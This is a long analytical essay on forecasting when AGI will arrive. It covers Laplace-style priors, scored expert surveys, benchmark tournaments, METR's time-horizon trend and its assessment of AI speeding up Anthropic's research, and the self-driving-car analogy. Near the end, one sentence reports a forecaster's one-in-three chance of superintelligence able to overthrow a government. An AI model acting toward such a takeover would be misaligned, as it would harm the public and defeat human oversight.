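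Davidson then combined the versions, with 30% of the weight on each and 10% on AGI being impossible, and adjusted the weights according to how well each had predicted the years of failure. Log scores call for the same adjustment. For example, someone in 1956 might have given equal weight to first-year chances of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. Those chances imply probabilities of 12%, 61% and 94% that 64 years would pass without AGI, so by 2020 the weights should be about 7%, 36% and 56%. Davidson's combined estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%. If AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, the central estimate would fall to 4.6%, mostly because fewer years would remain.

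People have wanted machines to do their work for thousands of years, so a sceptic could start counting before 1956. Because inventors made far less progress in an ancient year than in a modern one, Davidson weighted the years by population, economic growth or technological progress. The seven millennia before 1956 then amounted to about 140 to 220 modern years. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, including them lowers the estimate for 2036 from 4% to about 3%. If every year since 5000 BC counted equally, the estimate would fall to 0.2%.

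### Objections

Sometimes people can see that they are getting closer, but the rule ignores this. It treats 2026 like 1973, apart from the extra years of failure, although AI can now prove theorems that no person had proved. Similarly, the advocate Bruce Friedrich, who correctly predicted in March 2018 that expensive cultured meat would be on sale within two to three years, objects to people who have declared the industry dead. In *Cultivated Meat Has Been Declared Dead. I Remain Optimistic* (2026), he contrasts a tasting in 2016, when he guessed that a single nugget shared by two people cost $15,000, with a five-course dinner for more than 60 in 2025.

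Davidson accepts this objection and considers the framework less useful when people can measure the distance to the goal. For AI, he regards it as a starting point to adjust in light of other evidence. But visible progress has misled people too. A 1982 article in *Fortune* warned of the "first-step fallacy", in which people see a simple program work and expect a useful machine to follow. Dostert made that mistake with his 1954 translation machine.

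The chance of success also changes from year to year. A commenter on *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* argues that better technology should make AGI more likely each year, but the rule's estimate only falls. Davidson tested this by supposing that AGI requires several separate achievements. The yearly chance then starts very low, rises for decades and slowly declines. When he kept the chance of success in the first 100 years the same, the estimate for 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and 6.9% with 100. The changes are small because the model assumes nothing about how many achievements remain. For fusion, the budget cuts lowered the yearly chance. A year with little money should count as less than a full trial, so counting calendar years makes fusion's record look worse than it is.

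Another commenter, on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, Epoch AI's guide to the framework, calls it useless. The commenter argues that there was no clear first trial, and that knowing its chance of success wouldn't help estimate the chances of later ones. The criticism fits Laplace's version better than Davidson's. Davidson's 1 in 300 is another way of writing "25% within 100 years", and he chose it so that counting in months instead of years would give nearly the same answer. The 25% figure is still a matter of judgment.

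The last objection is that every technology that eventually arrived had a record of failure before it did. In 1987, 30 years after Simon's forecast about chess, Laplace's rule would have given a 24% chance that a computer would become champion within ten years, and Deep Blue won in 1997. A critic could have used the missed-dates argument against chess computers in 1996, when the list of failures was longest. But technologies that never arrive build up similar lists, so we can't tell the two apart from a run of failures. A forecast should therefore depend on how often goals of that kind are eventually reached, which *b* is supposed to capture.

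Davidson proposes testing the method by listing what people in 1920 expected to be the great inventions of the century and checking whether the method's probabilities matched what followed. Kahn and Wiener's 1967 list of 100 innovations would also suit this test, because they wrote it before anyone knew which ones would succeed. More than half had not arrived by 2000, and counting how many of those have arrived since would show how often innovations that miss a forecast date arrive in the next few decades.

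## Forecasts of AI progress since 2016

AI researchers have made a list of dated predictions much like Kahn and Wiener's, and many of the dates have now passed. In May and June 2016, a team led by Katja Grace wrote to everyone who had published at the two leading machine learning conferences in 2015 and asked when AI would reach 32 milestones. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that 352 people, or 21%, replied. Some respondents named the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. Others gave the chance of reaching it within 10, 25 and 50 years. The team fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50%.

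| Milestone | Date in the 2016 survey | Outcome | Time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best people at the video game Angry Birds | 2019 | not by 2023 | at least 2.3 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | 2019 | about 0.9 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | not by 2023 | at least 1.2 |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place as well as a person | 2024 | 2022, on one grading | about 0.8 |
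| Translate as well as a bilingual amateur | 2024 | by 2025 | at most 1.1 |
| Write simple Python programs | 2024 | 2021 | about 0.6 |
| Write a good school history essay | 2026 | 2023 | about 0.7 |
| Drive a truck better and more cheaply than a person | 2027 | not yet | open |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | by September 2026 | at most 0.3 |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals | about 2060 | arguably 2026 | about 0.25 |

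The outcomes up to 2023 come from *Through a Glass Darkly*, in which Alexander graded the whole list that year. One of his tables dates transcription to 2022 and another marks it as not yet done, so that row is uncertain. The translation question named Czech, Chinese and Arabic as difficult languages. By 2025 machines translated into Czech and Chinese better than professionals and into Egyptian Arabic nearly as well, so they had surely passed amateurs. The last milestone also required the machine to come up with the theorems itself, and whether it has done so is harder to judge than whether its proofs are correct.

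The researchers did fairly well on the milestones they expected within ten years. Four of the seven that had come due by 2026 have ratios between 0.7 and 1.3. Their two long forecasts were decades too late. The large reviews of older forecasts also found some skill at ten years and very little at 30. The researchers also misjudged which tasks were hard, since they expected a robot to fold laundry 28 years before a computer could match the best Putnam students. The truck forecast is not due until 2027, but it looks too early, because no company claims to have a self-driving vehicle that works everywhere.

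The answers also depended heavily on the wording. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, meaning machines that could do "every task" better and more cheaply than people, and the median answer was 45 years. They asked others when machines would be able to do every occupation, and the median answer was 122 years. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second date should not have been later. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, and those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. Respondents' seniority and citation counts made no clear difference.

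Alexander praised the researchers for predicting exactly the right year, 2023, for AI to be able to write school essays. But he used only the answers from people who were asked to name a year. Grace and colleagues averaged the answers to both versions of the question, which gives 2026.

### Later surveys

Grace's team repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same wording, and about 740 researchers replied. The list of tasks still included poker, which a program called Pluribus had mastered in 2019. The median forecast was 2027 for poker and 2025 for writing a simple sorting program, which AI had already done in 2021.

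Alexander considered whether questions about milestones AI had already met had confused respondents. To check, he looked at ChatGPT, which came out about three months after the survey closed. His judges ruled that it met five more milestones, which the respondents had predicted were four to ten years away. He also found almost no correlation (0.1 to 0.2) between the order in which respondents expected AI to reach the milestones and the actual order.

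Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a number of years that sounded sensible, such as six for something moderately hard, and would have chosen the same number in any year. If so, every forecast date should have moved six years later between the surveys. If respondents had stuck to their original dates, none would have moved. The median date moved three years later, so the result seems to fall halfway between these two patterns. The mathematics forecasts moved earlier instead. By Alexander's figures, the Putnam date moved from 2051 to 2027, and the date for publishable theorems from 2066 to 2037.

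*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that researchers surveyed in late 2019 gave a median date of 2060 for high-level machine intelligence, almost the same as in 2016, even though several of their nearer-term forecasts had moved earlier. In October 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, Grace's team surveyed 2,778 researchers, and the median was 2047. The median for automating every occupation was still 2116. Nobody can score these medians yet, but the 2016 respondents also gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2025. Its absence has lowered their log score by only 0.11.

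### Predicting test scores

Forecasts of scores on AI tests, or benchmarks, are easier to check. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, started a contest in which forecasters predicted the best scores as of June 2022. He reported in *AI Forecasting* (2022) that they expected 13% on MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, and the result was 50%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, they expected 57% and the result was 68%. The best earlier score on MATH was about 7%, and the test was only a few months old, so forecasters had no trend to extend.

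The Forecasting Research Institute asked similar questions in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants, who were superforecasters and experts, worked in teams and tried to change each other's minds. They stopped updating their forecasts a month before ChatGPT came out. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the outcomes that occurred.

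| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The average log score is −2.6 for the superforecasters and −1.6 for the experts. The four outcomes would favour the experts by about 65 to 1 if they were independent, but all four depended on how fast language models improved, so the superforecasters may have made the same mistake on all four. Both groups expected green hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did, and carbon-capture machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide as they did, so the superforecasters were not cautious about technology in general.

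On the 38 questions with known answers, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did worse than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's, but it didn't beat the rule either. This supports extrapolation, though not strongly for AI, because many of the questions concerned quantities that change slowly.

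The participants also forecast when an "advanced AI" would arrive, meaning a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test, answer expert questions in many fields, solve programming interview problems and quickly learn an old Atari game. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) gives a median of 2060 for superforecasters and 2046 for experts, only nine of whom worked on AI. The participants underestimated AI progress, which is a reason to expect an earlier date. But the institute found no correlation between their short-run accuracy and their views on long-run risks, so short-run accuracy doesn't show whose long-range forecasts to trust.

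### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a site that tracks AI progress, asked people to predict where several measures would stand a year later, and 421 replied. The respondents are a useful comparison because they were optimistic about AI, with half expecting high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

| Measure | At the start | Forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
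|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, machine learning engineering (1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, repairs to real software | 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, professional hacking puzzles | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

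Respondents gave two main reasons for their Cybench forecasts, which were too low. Some thought the test was hard and did not extrapolate from past scores, which would probably have helped. Others expected companies to hide high scores, because publishing them would advertise that their models could hack. Forecasts for SWE-Bench Verified were too high, partly because respondents thought developers would train specifically for a test they liked to advertise.

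Extrapolating past growth would have underestimated revenue. The starting figure was out of date, and $6.4 billion would have been closer. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that the leading companies' revenue had grown 3.2-fold in 2024. Extending that growth from $6.4 billion gives about $20 billion, still a third too low, because revenue grew nearly fivefold. Todd estimates that revenue was growing at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026.

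People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but their forecasts were no more accurate. Some people who expect it later also expect test scores to rise quickly, but doubt that the scores measure progress towards AGI.

Extrapolating a steady trend in scores would have failed badly on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. The best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The main FrontierMath score had risen about 17 points in 2025, and applying that pace to Tier 4 would have given a forecast of about 25%. When most problems on a test are of similar difficulty, scores can stay low for years and then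 rise quickly as models reach that level. After that, the test can no longer measure further progress, and Epoch AI has declared Tier 4 saturated.

### Measuring AI by the length of tasks

The nonprofit Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR) proposed a scale with no upper limit in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its researchers timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then had AI models attempt the same tasks. A model usually succeeds less often on tasks that take people longer. For each model they fitted a curve:

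log-odds of success = β × (log *h* − log *t*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs to complete a task, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the log-odds are zero and the model succeeds half the time, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. If *h* is one hour and β is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are for people, not how long the model works.

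In March 2025, METR reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and had reached about 50 minutes, and that progress might have sped up in 2024. Greenblatt later estimated, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), that the doubling time was about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The table starts from the 50 minutes, measured on a model from February 2025, and extends it at METR's pace and at Greenblatt's faster one. The result for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an AXRP podcast interview.

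| Model | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 135 days | METR's measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 2.0 hours | 3.4 hours | 4.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 2.6 hours | 5.0 hours | about 12 hours |

Both extrapolations underestimated progress. Epoch AI fitted several curves to past data on four measures of AI ability and checked which best predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the measures, including METR's, showed acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models. Extrapolations that assume a constant doubling time can't predict such a change.

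Forecasts of the time horizon that relied on judgement have been both too fast and too slow. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that the horizon might reach eight hours by August 2025, which proved much too fast. In January 2026 Cotra calculated that the trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and raised the forecast to 24 in case progress had sped up. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), written in March, gave a new guess of over 100 hours. The January adjustment for faster progress had been in the right direction but much too small.

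The individual measurements are rough. METR's range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because its set had only 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, and the model had solved 14 of them at least once. METR had guessed some of the human times without timing anyone. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the figures with this uncertainty included. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. At one doubling every 135 days, that would change a forecast date by only about five months.

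Equal steps on the time-horizon scale may not mean equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. The best models had passed this range by March 2025, so it can't explain why the horizon has grown so quickly since.

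### Faster progress at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tested whether AI was speeding up its own development. Anthropic invited METR's researchers in as it prepared to sell shares to the public, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR's researchers examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees.

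METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

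Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* what the doubling would require. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. If computation and algorithms had contributed equally to past gains in ability and only algorithms sped up, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Better algorithms come from researchers' work and from computation for experiments. If those matter equally, tripling the pace with the same computation takes nine (3²) times as much work. After allowing for other shares and for good ideas becoming harder to find, Cotra arrives at a roughly tenfold speed-up in researchers' work. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times.

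The answer depends heavily on the estimated speedup in progress. If progress is 1.4 times as fast, the same arithmetic with equal shares gives algorithms improving 1.8 times as fast and researchers doing only about three times as much work. Cotra also notes that a naive extrapolation, in which each gain speeds up the next, would lead to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next 12 months. But the extrapolation requires the rate of progress to keep rising, and the faster pace has lasted only about a year, which gives less data than Olson had when he projected the safety of self-driving cars.

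### From test scores to real work

Most of the measures that have risen fastest use tasks with answers a computer can check. Developers can use such tasks for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for each success, so the abilities that are easiest to measure are also the easiest to train. Trends in these measures may be a poor guide to progress on work where success is vague or takes months to confirm. Epoch AI raises this concern about RE-Bench, whose well-defined problems give quick feedback, unlike real AI research on millions of lines of code.

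*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's November 2026 update, which tested models on both verifiable tasks and tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new task set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. But when models designed new AI tests, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results cover only two kinds of task and don't show how fast models are improving at them. A forecaster would need several years of such scores to extend a trend in judgement.

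Transformer's *Against the METR graph* says people post the time-horizon chart to suggest that AI will soon replace a large share of office workers. The chart can't support that claim alone, since it measures mostly software tasks at a 50% success rate, and few employers would accept work that fails half the time. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises a more basic objection. No scale of AI ability has a unit that represents the same amount everywhere on the scale, as a degree Celsius does, so even a perfect exponential curve on a benchmark need not mean that ability is growing exponentially.

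Revenue is some evidence against these doubts, because customers pay for work they find useful, and the AI Digest forecasters underestimated revenue more than they underestimated any benchmark score. National productivity has so far risen much less. Both facts are consistent with models that are very useful for some tasks and of little use for others.

The time horizon may also lose its meaning as tasks get longer. Cotra noted in March that a month-long software project usually consists of smaller pieces, much as a school test with 100 questions is 100 half-minute tasks. If so, models that can reliably do two weeks of work could complete projects of any length by dividing them among themselves. But someone still has to decide how to divide the project and check that the pieces fit together. Cotra guesses that dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could itself be a two-month task, and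 that it would depend on the kind of judgement METR's models lacked in November.

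## Which comparisons apply to AI timelines

Forecasters who disagree about whether AI will do open-ended work as well as checkable tasks often also disagree about which past cases are similar. Someone who thinks AI research resembles chess expects machines to surpass the best people soon after becoming competitive with them. Someone who thinks it resembles driving expects a decade or more between an impressive demonstration and a dependable product. Both can cite real cases to support their view.

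### The reference class problem

Philosophers call this difficulty the reference class problem. Hájek explains in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that an event's probability can change with how we classify it. For a 60-year-old who smokes and runs marathons, records of smokers and records of marathon runners give different chances of living to 80. AGI can likewise be classed as a research goal, a piece of software or an attempt to match an organ of the body. Davidson's four classes gave probabilities of AGI by 2036 ranging from about 1% to 9%.

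Hájek argues that all the main interpretations of probability face versions of the reference class problem, including the one that treats probability as a personal degree of belief, although the problem is usually thought to affect only the one that defines probability as how often something happens in a class. A forecaster therefore can't avoid it by calling a number an opinion. An insurer that makes thousands of predictions can reduce the problem with statistics, but those tools don't settle a single case such as AGI.

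Debaters can exploit this freedom. Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, listed the things he had heard people call "the outside view". The list included reference classes, but also extending a trend, deferring to experts and doubting a claim because it sounded like science fiction. Cotra's model was on both this list and his list of things people called the inside view. He thinks people use the good reputation of reference classes to support much weaker reasoning, and he wants forecasters to drop the term "outside view" and say exactly what they are doing. Listeners could then ask which class a forecaster had used, and why. Yudkowsky doubted that changing the term would stop people from picking classes to suit their answers.

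Yudkowsky also proposed a test, under which a comparison is merely an analogy if the new case differs from the members of a class more than they differ from one another. A new road easily passes this test when compared with other roads, but AGI probably fails it when compared with industrial technologies. Electric motors, cars and telephones are very different from one another, but all of them needed people to run them, and AGI might not.

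Training in comparison classes seems to make forecasters more accurate. Between 2011 and 2015 the Good Judgment Project, a university-based team, competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. It randomly assigned volunteers to either no training or up to an hour of training, which taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, average independent estimates and watch for common biases. Each year the volunteers could choose from at least 100 questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. In all four years the trained forecasters' errors were 6% to 12% smaller than those of the untrained forecasters, measured by the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome.

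In the fourth year, trained forecasters recorded which of ten principles they had used for each forecast. Using comparison classes was the principle most closely linked with accuracy. However, the forecasters chose the principles themselves, so they may have used comparison classes more often on easier questions. The questions also suited the method, since they covered events with many past cases, such as missile tests, and were answered within months. Nobody has run such an experiment on inventions that don't exist yet.

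### From cars to AGI

Sceptics about AGI often point to self-driving cars. In *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019), Brooks argued that AGI can't arrive before self-driving cars, because any machine with general human abilities could drive. Urmson had put the cars 30 to 50 years away, so Brooks concluded that AGI was at least that far off. In talks, he was giving the year 2300 for AGI.

The logic is valid if AGI includes driving, but Urmson's range of 30 to 50 years was for widespread use, not for when a machine could first drive. When a commenter pointed out that Urmson expected small deployments much sooner, Brooks replied that the range referred to Level 5, a car that can drive anywhere. Even then, Urmson was estimating how long the work would take people. If AGI arrived in 2035, it could help finish developing the cars, and his estimate would no longer apply.

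A later version of the argument uses probability instead of a fixed bound. *If AGI is imminent, why can't I hail a robotaxi?*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in late 2023, argues that the lack of Level 5 self-driving cars is evidence against AGI by 2030 or 2035. This holds if a world on track for AGI by then would probably have solved Level 5 driving by 2023.

To see how strong this evidence is, suppose someone starts with a 50% chance of AGI by 2035. They think there was a 60% chance that driving would still be unsolved in 2023 if AGI is coming by 2035, and a 95% chance if it isn't. Their estimate should then fall to 0.30/(0.30 + 0.475), or 39%. If the 60% is really 90%, it falls only to 49%. One reason for choosing the higher figure, given by a reader, is that neural networks were a neglected part of AI 12 years before the essay, so another 12 years could be long enough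 for a whole new approach to develop.

The right figure depends partly on how much easier driving is than the rest of AGI. In *Self driving car bets*, Christiano doubts that it is easier at all, because evolution made people excellent at perceiving the world and reacting quickly. Driving could therefore be as hard for a machine as engineering or science. The evidence so far supports his view. By late 2026, AI had solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, while no company had a car that could drive everywhere.

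Cars also have little computing power because they have to carry their own chips, whereas developers can run a larger language model in a data centre. One commenter on Christiano's post calculated that Tesla's chip used 36 watts, less than 1% of the battery over ten hours of driving. A chip that used ten times as much would cut the car's range by about 6%, and one that used 100 times as much would cripple the car. The robotaxi essay called this the most plausible objection to the argument, but questioned why Tesla didn't test a car with its boot full of chips.

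Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving AI from 2017 to 2022, blames the long wait for self-driving cars on the difficulty of making them reliable. *Self-driving cars aren’t nearly a solved problem*, a Substack essay, quotes an interview he gave in October 2025. Around 2014, a friend at Google's self-driving project gave him a perfect ride around Palo Alto, and he thought the product was very close. He now describes the work as a "march of nines", in which each further nine of reliability, from 90% to 99% to 99.9%, takes as much work as the one before.

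If each nine of reliability takes the same time, the failure rate falls exponentially, as in Olson's forecast for self-driving cars. Karpathy guessed that Tesla had got through two or three nines in his five years there, or one every 1.7 to 2.5 years. Olson's doubling every 16 months implies one every 4.4 years. Forecasting a date from either pace also requires deciding how many nines are enough, which depends on the task. Matching human drivers, at one death per 100 million miles, takes about eight nines per mile, while one nine may be enough for a first draft of an email.

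Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, gave a slightly different explanation in 2025. Asked about cars that could drive anywhere, he said the real challenge was "building confidence" in the technology, not its capabilities. He has a company to promote, but if he is right, some of the delay came from proving that the cars were safe, which matters much less for a machine whose mistakes do little harm. One reader of the robotaxi essay went further and called the remaining barriers political and regulatory, but Cruise's remote operators were stepping in every 2.5 to 5 miles at the time, so at least one company's cars were not ready.

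Karpathy thinks serious software has the same problem as driving, since one mistake can expose millions of people's Social Security numbers. Christiano thinks most jobs are different. Drivers make a long series of snap judgements, whereas programmers can test and rethink their code before releasing it. Both may be right about different kinds of software. Even rare errors in a bank's payment system can do serious harm, but an experiment inside an AI company can fail many times and do little harm. Forecasts that AI will speed up its own development depend mostly on work like these experiments.

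Much of the evidence from cars also concerns use rather than ability. Karpathy calls self-driving "nowhere near done" because by "done" he means driving on such a scale that people don't need licences. Another commenter on Christiano's post likewise expects AI assistants to appear long before systems that can replace a worker outright. But AI could become far more capable while older systems were still spreading. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander expects AI to pass the greatest human geniuses before human-level AI has finished spreading. His median for the time between the two levels is four years, with a 25% chance of less than one year and a 25% chance of more than ten. He cites chess and Go, where he says machines took only a few years to go from beating some professionals to beating everyone. That is true of Go, but in chess it took about nine years, counting from the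 computer Deep Thought's win over the grandmaster Bent Larsen in 1988.

Losing his bets on cars changed Christiano's views on AI only a little. In 2023 he thought he should have given robotaxis in ten cities a 30% to 40% chance instead of 60%, but he still gave a 30% chance that by July 2033 AI would have as much economic impact as cheap simulations of human experts. He noted that people working on cars had thought 30% was too high for cars, while the AI researchers he most respected thought it was too low for AI. The next three years of progress in AI changed his views much more. In November 2026 he gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows development, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

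### Four features to compare

A forecaster can ask what made each past technology fast or slow and look for the same features in the task being forecast, rather than arguing over whole technologies. Four features explain much of the record.

- **Inputs that people measure and that keep growing.** Solar prices and effective compute had long data series to extend, but human hibernation had none.
- **Cheap checking.** A chess program's developers knew at once whether it had won, while translators still disagree about what counts as a good translation.
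- **Costly rare errors.** Self-driving cars needed years of work on situations that most drivers never meet.
- **Dependence on equipment and rules.** Factories had to be rebuilt before electric motors paid off, and robotaxis needed permits.

| Type of work | Growing inputs | Cheap checking | Costly rare errors | Equipment and rules | Closest past case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | yes | yes, for proofs | no | no | chess and Go |
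| Coding | yes | mostly | sometimes | few | speech recognition |
| Office work | partly | rarely | often | many | machine translation, then factory electrification |
| Robotics | partly | sometimes | near people | many | self-driving cars |

AI companies can't keep increasing their computing power, the main input, at the recent rate. In August 2026 the founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that about a third of the computing power coming online that year was for OpenAI and Anthropic. Their share could at most triple, and after that their growth would depend on how fast the world builds chips and data centres.

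Mathematics scores best on all four features, and AI has advanced fastest there. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) recalls that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 but won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. In the autumn of 2026, an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that a mathematics institute chose in 2000. Toby Ord objects that there is little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Ideas also take much longer to check than proofs. In an interview, Patel and Grant Sanderson, who makes videos about mathematics, discussed conceptual breakthroughs whose value can take a century to become clear. Chess is no guide to that kind of work, because playing it doesn't require judging whether a new idea is valuable.

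Coding is nearly as easy to check, since programmers can run tests, and AI now does a good deal of it. Patel reports that by August 2026 Anthropic's Claude models led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The hard part of extending such trends is deciding where they should end. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, the AI Futures Project says that nobody knows which time horizon would let a company do without its programmers, or whether any finite one would. The group now prefers to measure how much AI speeds programmers up. It subtracts one from the speed-up to get the gain, then assumes the gain will keep doubling. If AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast and the gain of 0.5 doubles every six months, the gain after two years would be 8, and programmers would be nine times as fast. The forecaster still has to guess what speed-up would amount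 to replacing them.

Most office work has no equivalent of a proof or a test. Patel says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and that models which solve Millennium Prize problems can't edit his videos. Well-defined coding is a small part of the computing industry, which he puts at about 1% of the economy. As with translation, people may use AI widely for drafts while professionals keep checking anything important. Larger gains would require firms to reorganise, as factories did. Narayanan, who regards AI as a normal technology, makes a similar point in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He doesn't expect any laboratory milestone to put everyone out of work suddenly, though he allows that his framework could fail if AI began to improve itself.

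Robotics looks most like self-driving cars, but the harm an error can do varies with the task. A robot that folds a shirt badly harms nobody. Starship's delivery robots, which travel along pavements at walking pace, had made 100,000 deliveries by August 2019, more than a year before Waymo opened its driverless service to the public. But a commenter on Christiano's post calculated that they made about as many deliveries in the 18 months to April 2023 as in the 18 months before. This suggests that the low risk of harm let the robots start early but did not make them common.

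### How little four cases prove

These four features come from looking back at about half a dozen technologies, and other features might have fitted the same history just as well. There is a way to calculate how much such a small record can support. Suppose a type of comparison gave a roughly correct date in three cases out of four. Before seeing the cases, a forecaster with no idea how reliable it was might treat every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Each success makes the high rates more plausible and each failure makes the low ones more plausible. If the true rate is *p*, the plausibility of *p* after three successes and one failure is proportional to

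*p*³(1 − *p*)

The chance that the true rate lies below *x* is then 5*x*⁴ − 4*x*⁵. This equals 5% when *x* is 0.34 and 95% when *x* is 0.92, so the 90% interval runs from 34% to 92%. The best estimate for the next case is 67%, the same as Laplace's rule gives. The chance that the comparison is right less than half the time is 19%.

| Record | 90% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 25% to 90% |
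| 3 of 4 | 34% to 92% |
| 30 of 40 | 62% to 84% |

It is also hard to tell from a few cases which of two methods is better. If one type of comparison was right in three cases out of four and another in two out of four, there is only a 74% chance that the first is better. This calculation assumes that the cases are independent. Speech recognition and machine translation both improved in the 2010s because of neural networks, so a forecaster might reasonably count them as one case. If the first type of comparison was right about both, counting them once changes its record from three out of four to two out of three.

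When records are this short, forecasters should usually combine comparisons instead of choosing one. If a comparison with chess implies a 50% chance of AGI by 2030 and one with cars implies 5%, a forecaster who gives the chess comparison twice as much weight should estimate 35%. The weights are a matter of judgement, but stating them lets other people see where they disagree.

### Patel and Erdil

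Patel and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, weigh much the same history very differently. Earlier in 2026, Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Patel's main comparison is with mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand why a result is true, but AI companies mostly want a method that trains better models, whether or not anyone understands it. Persistence and wide reading can achieve a lot in such work. Patel's example is the transformer. A friend of his who works in AI research believes people could have invented it two years earlier, because they already had the main ideas. Patel expects automated research to make as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

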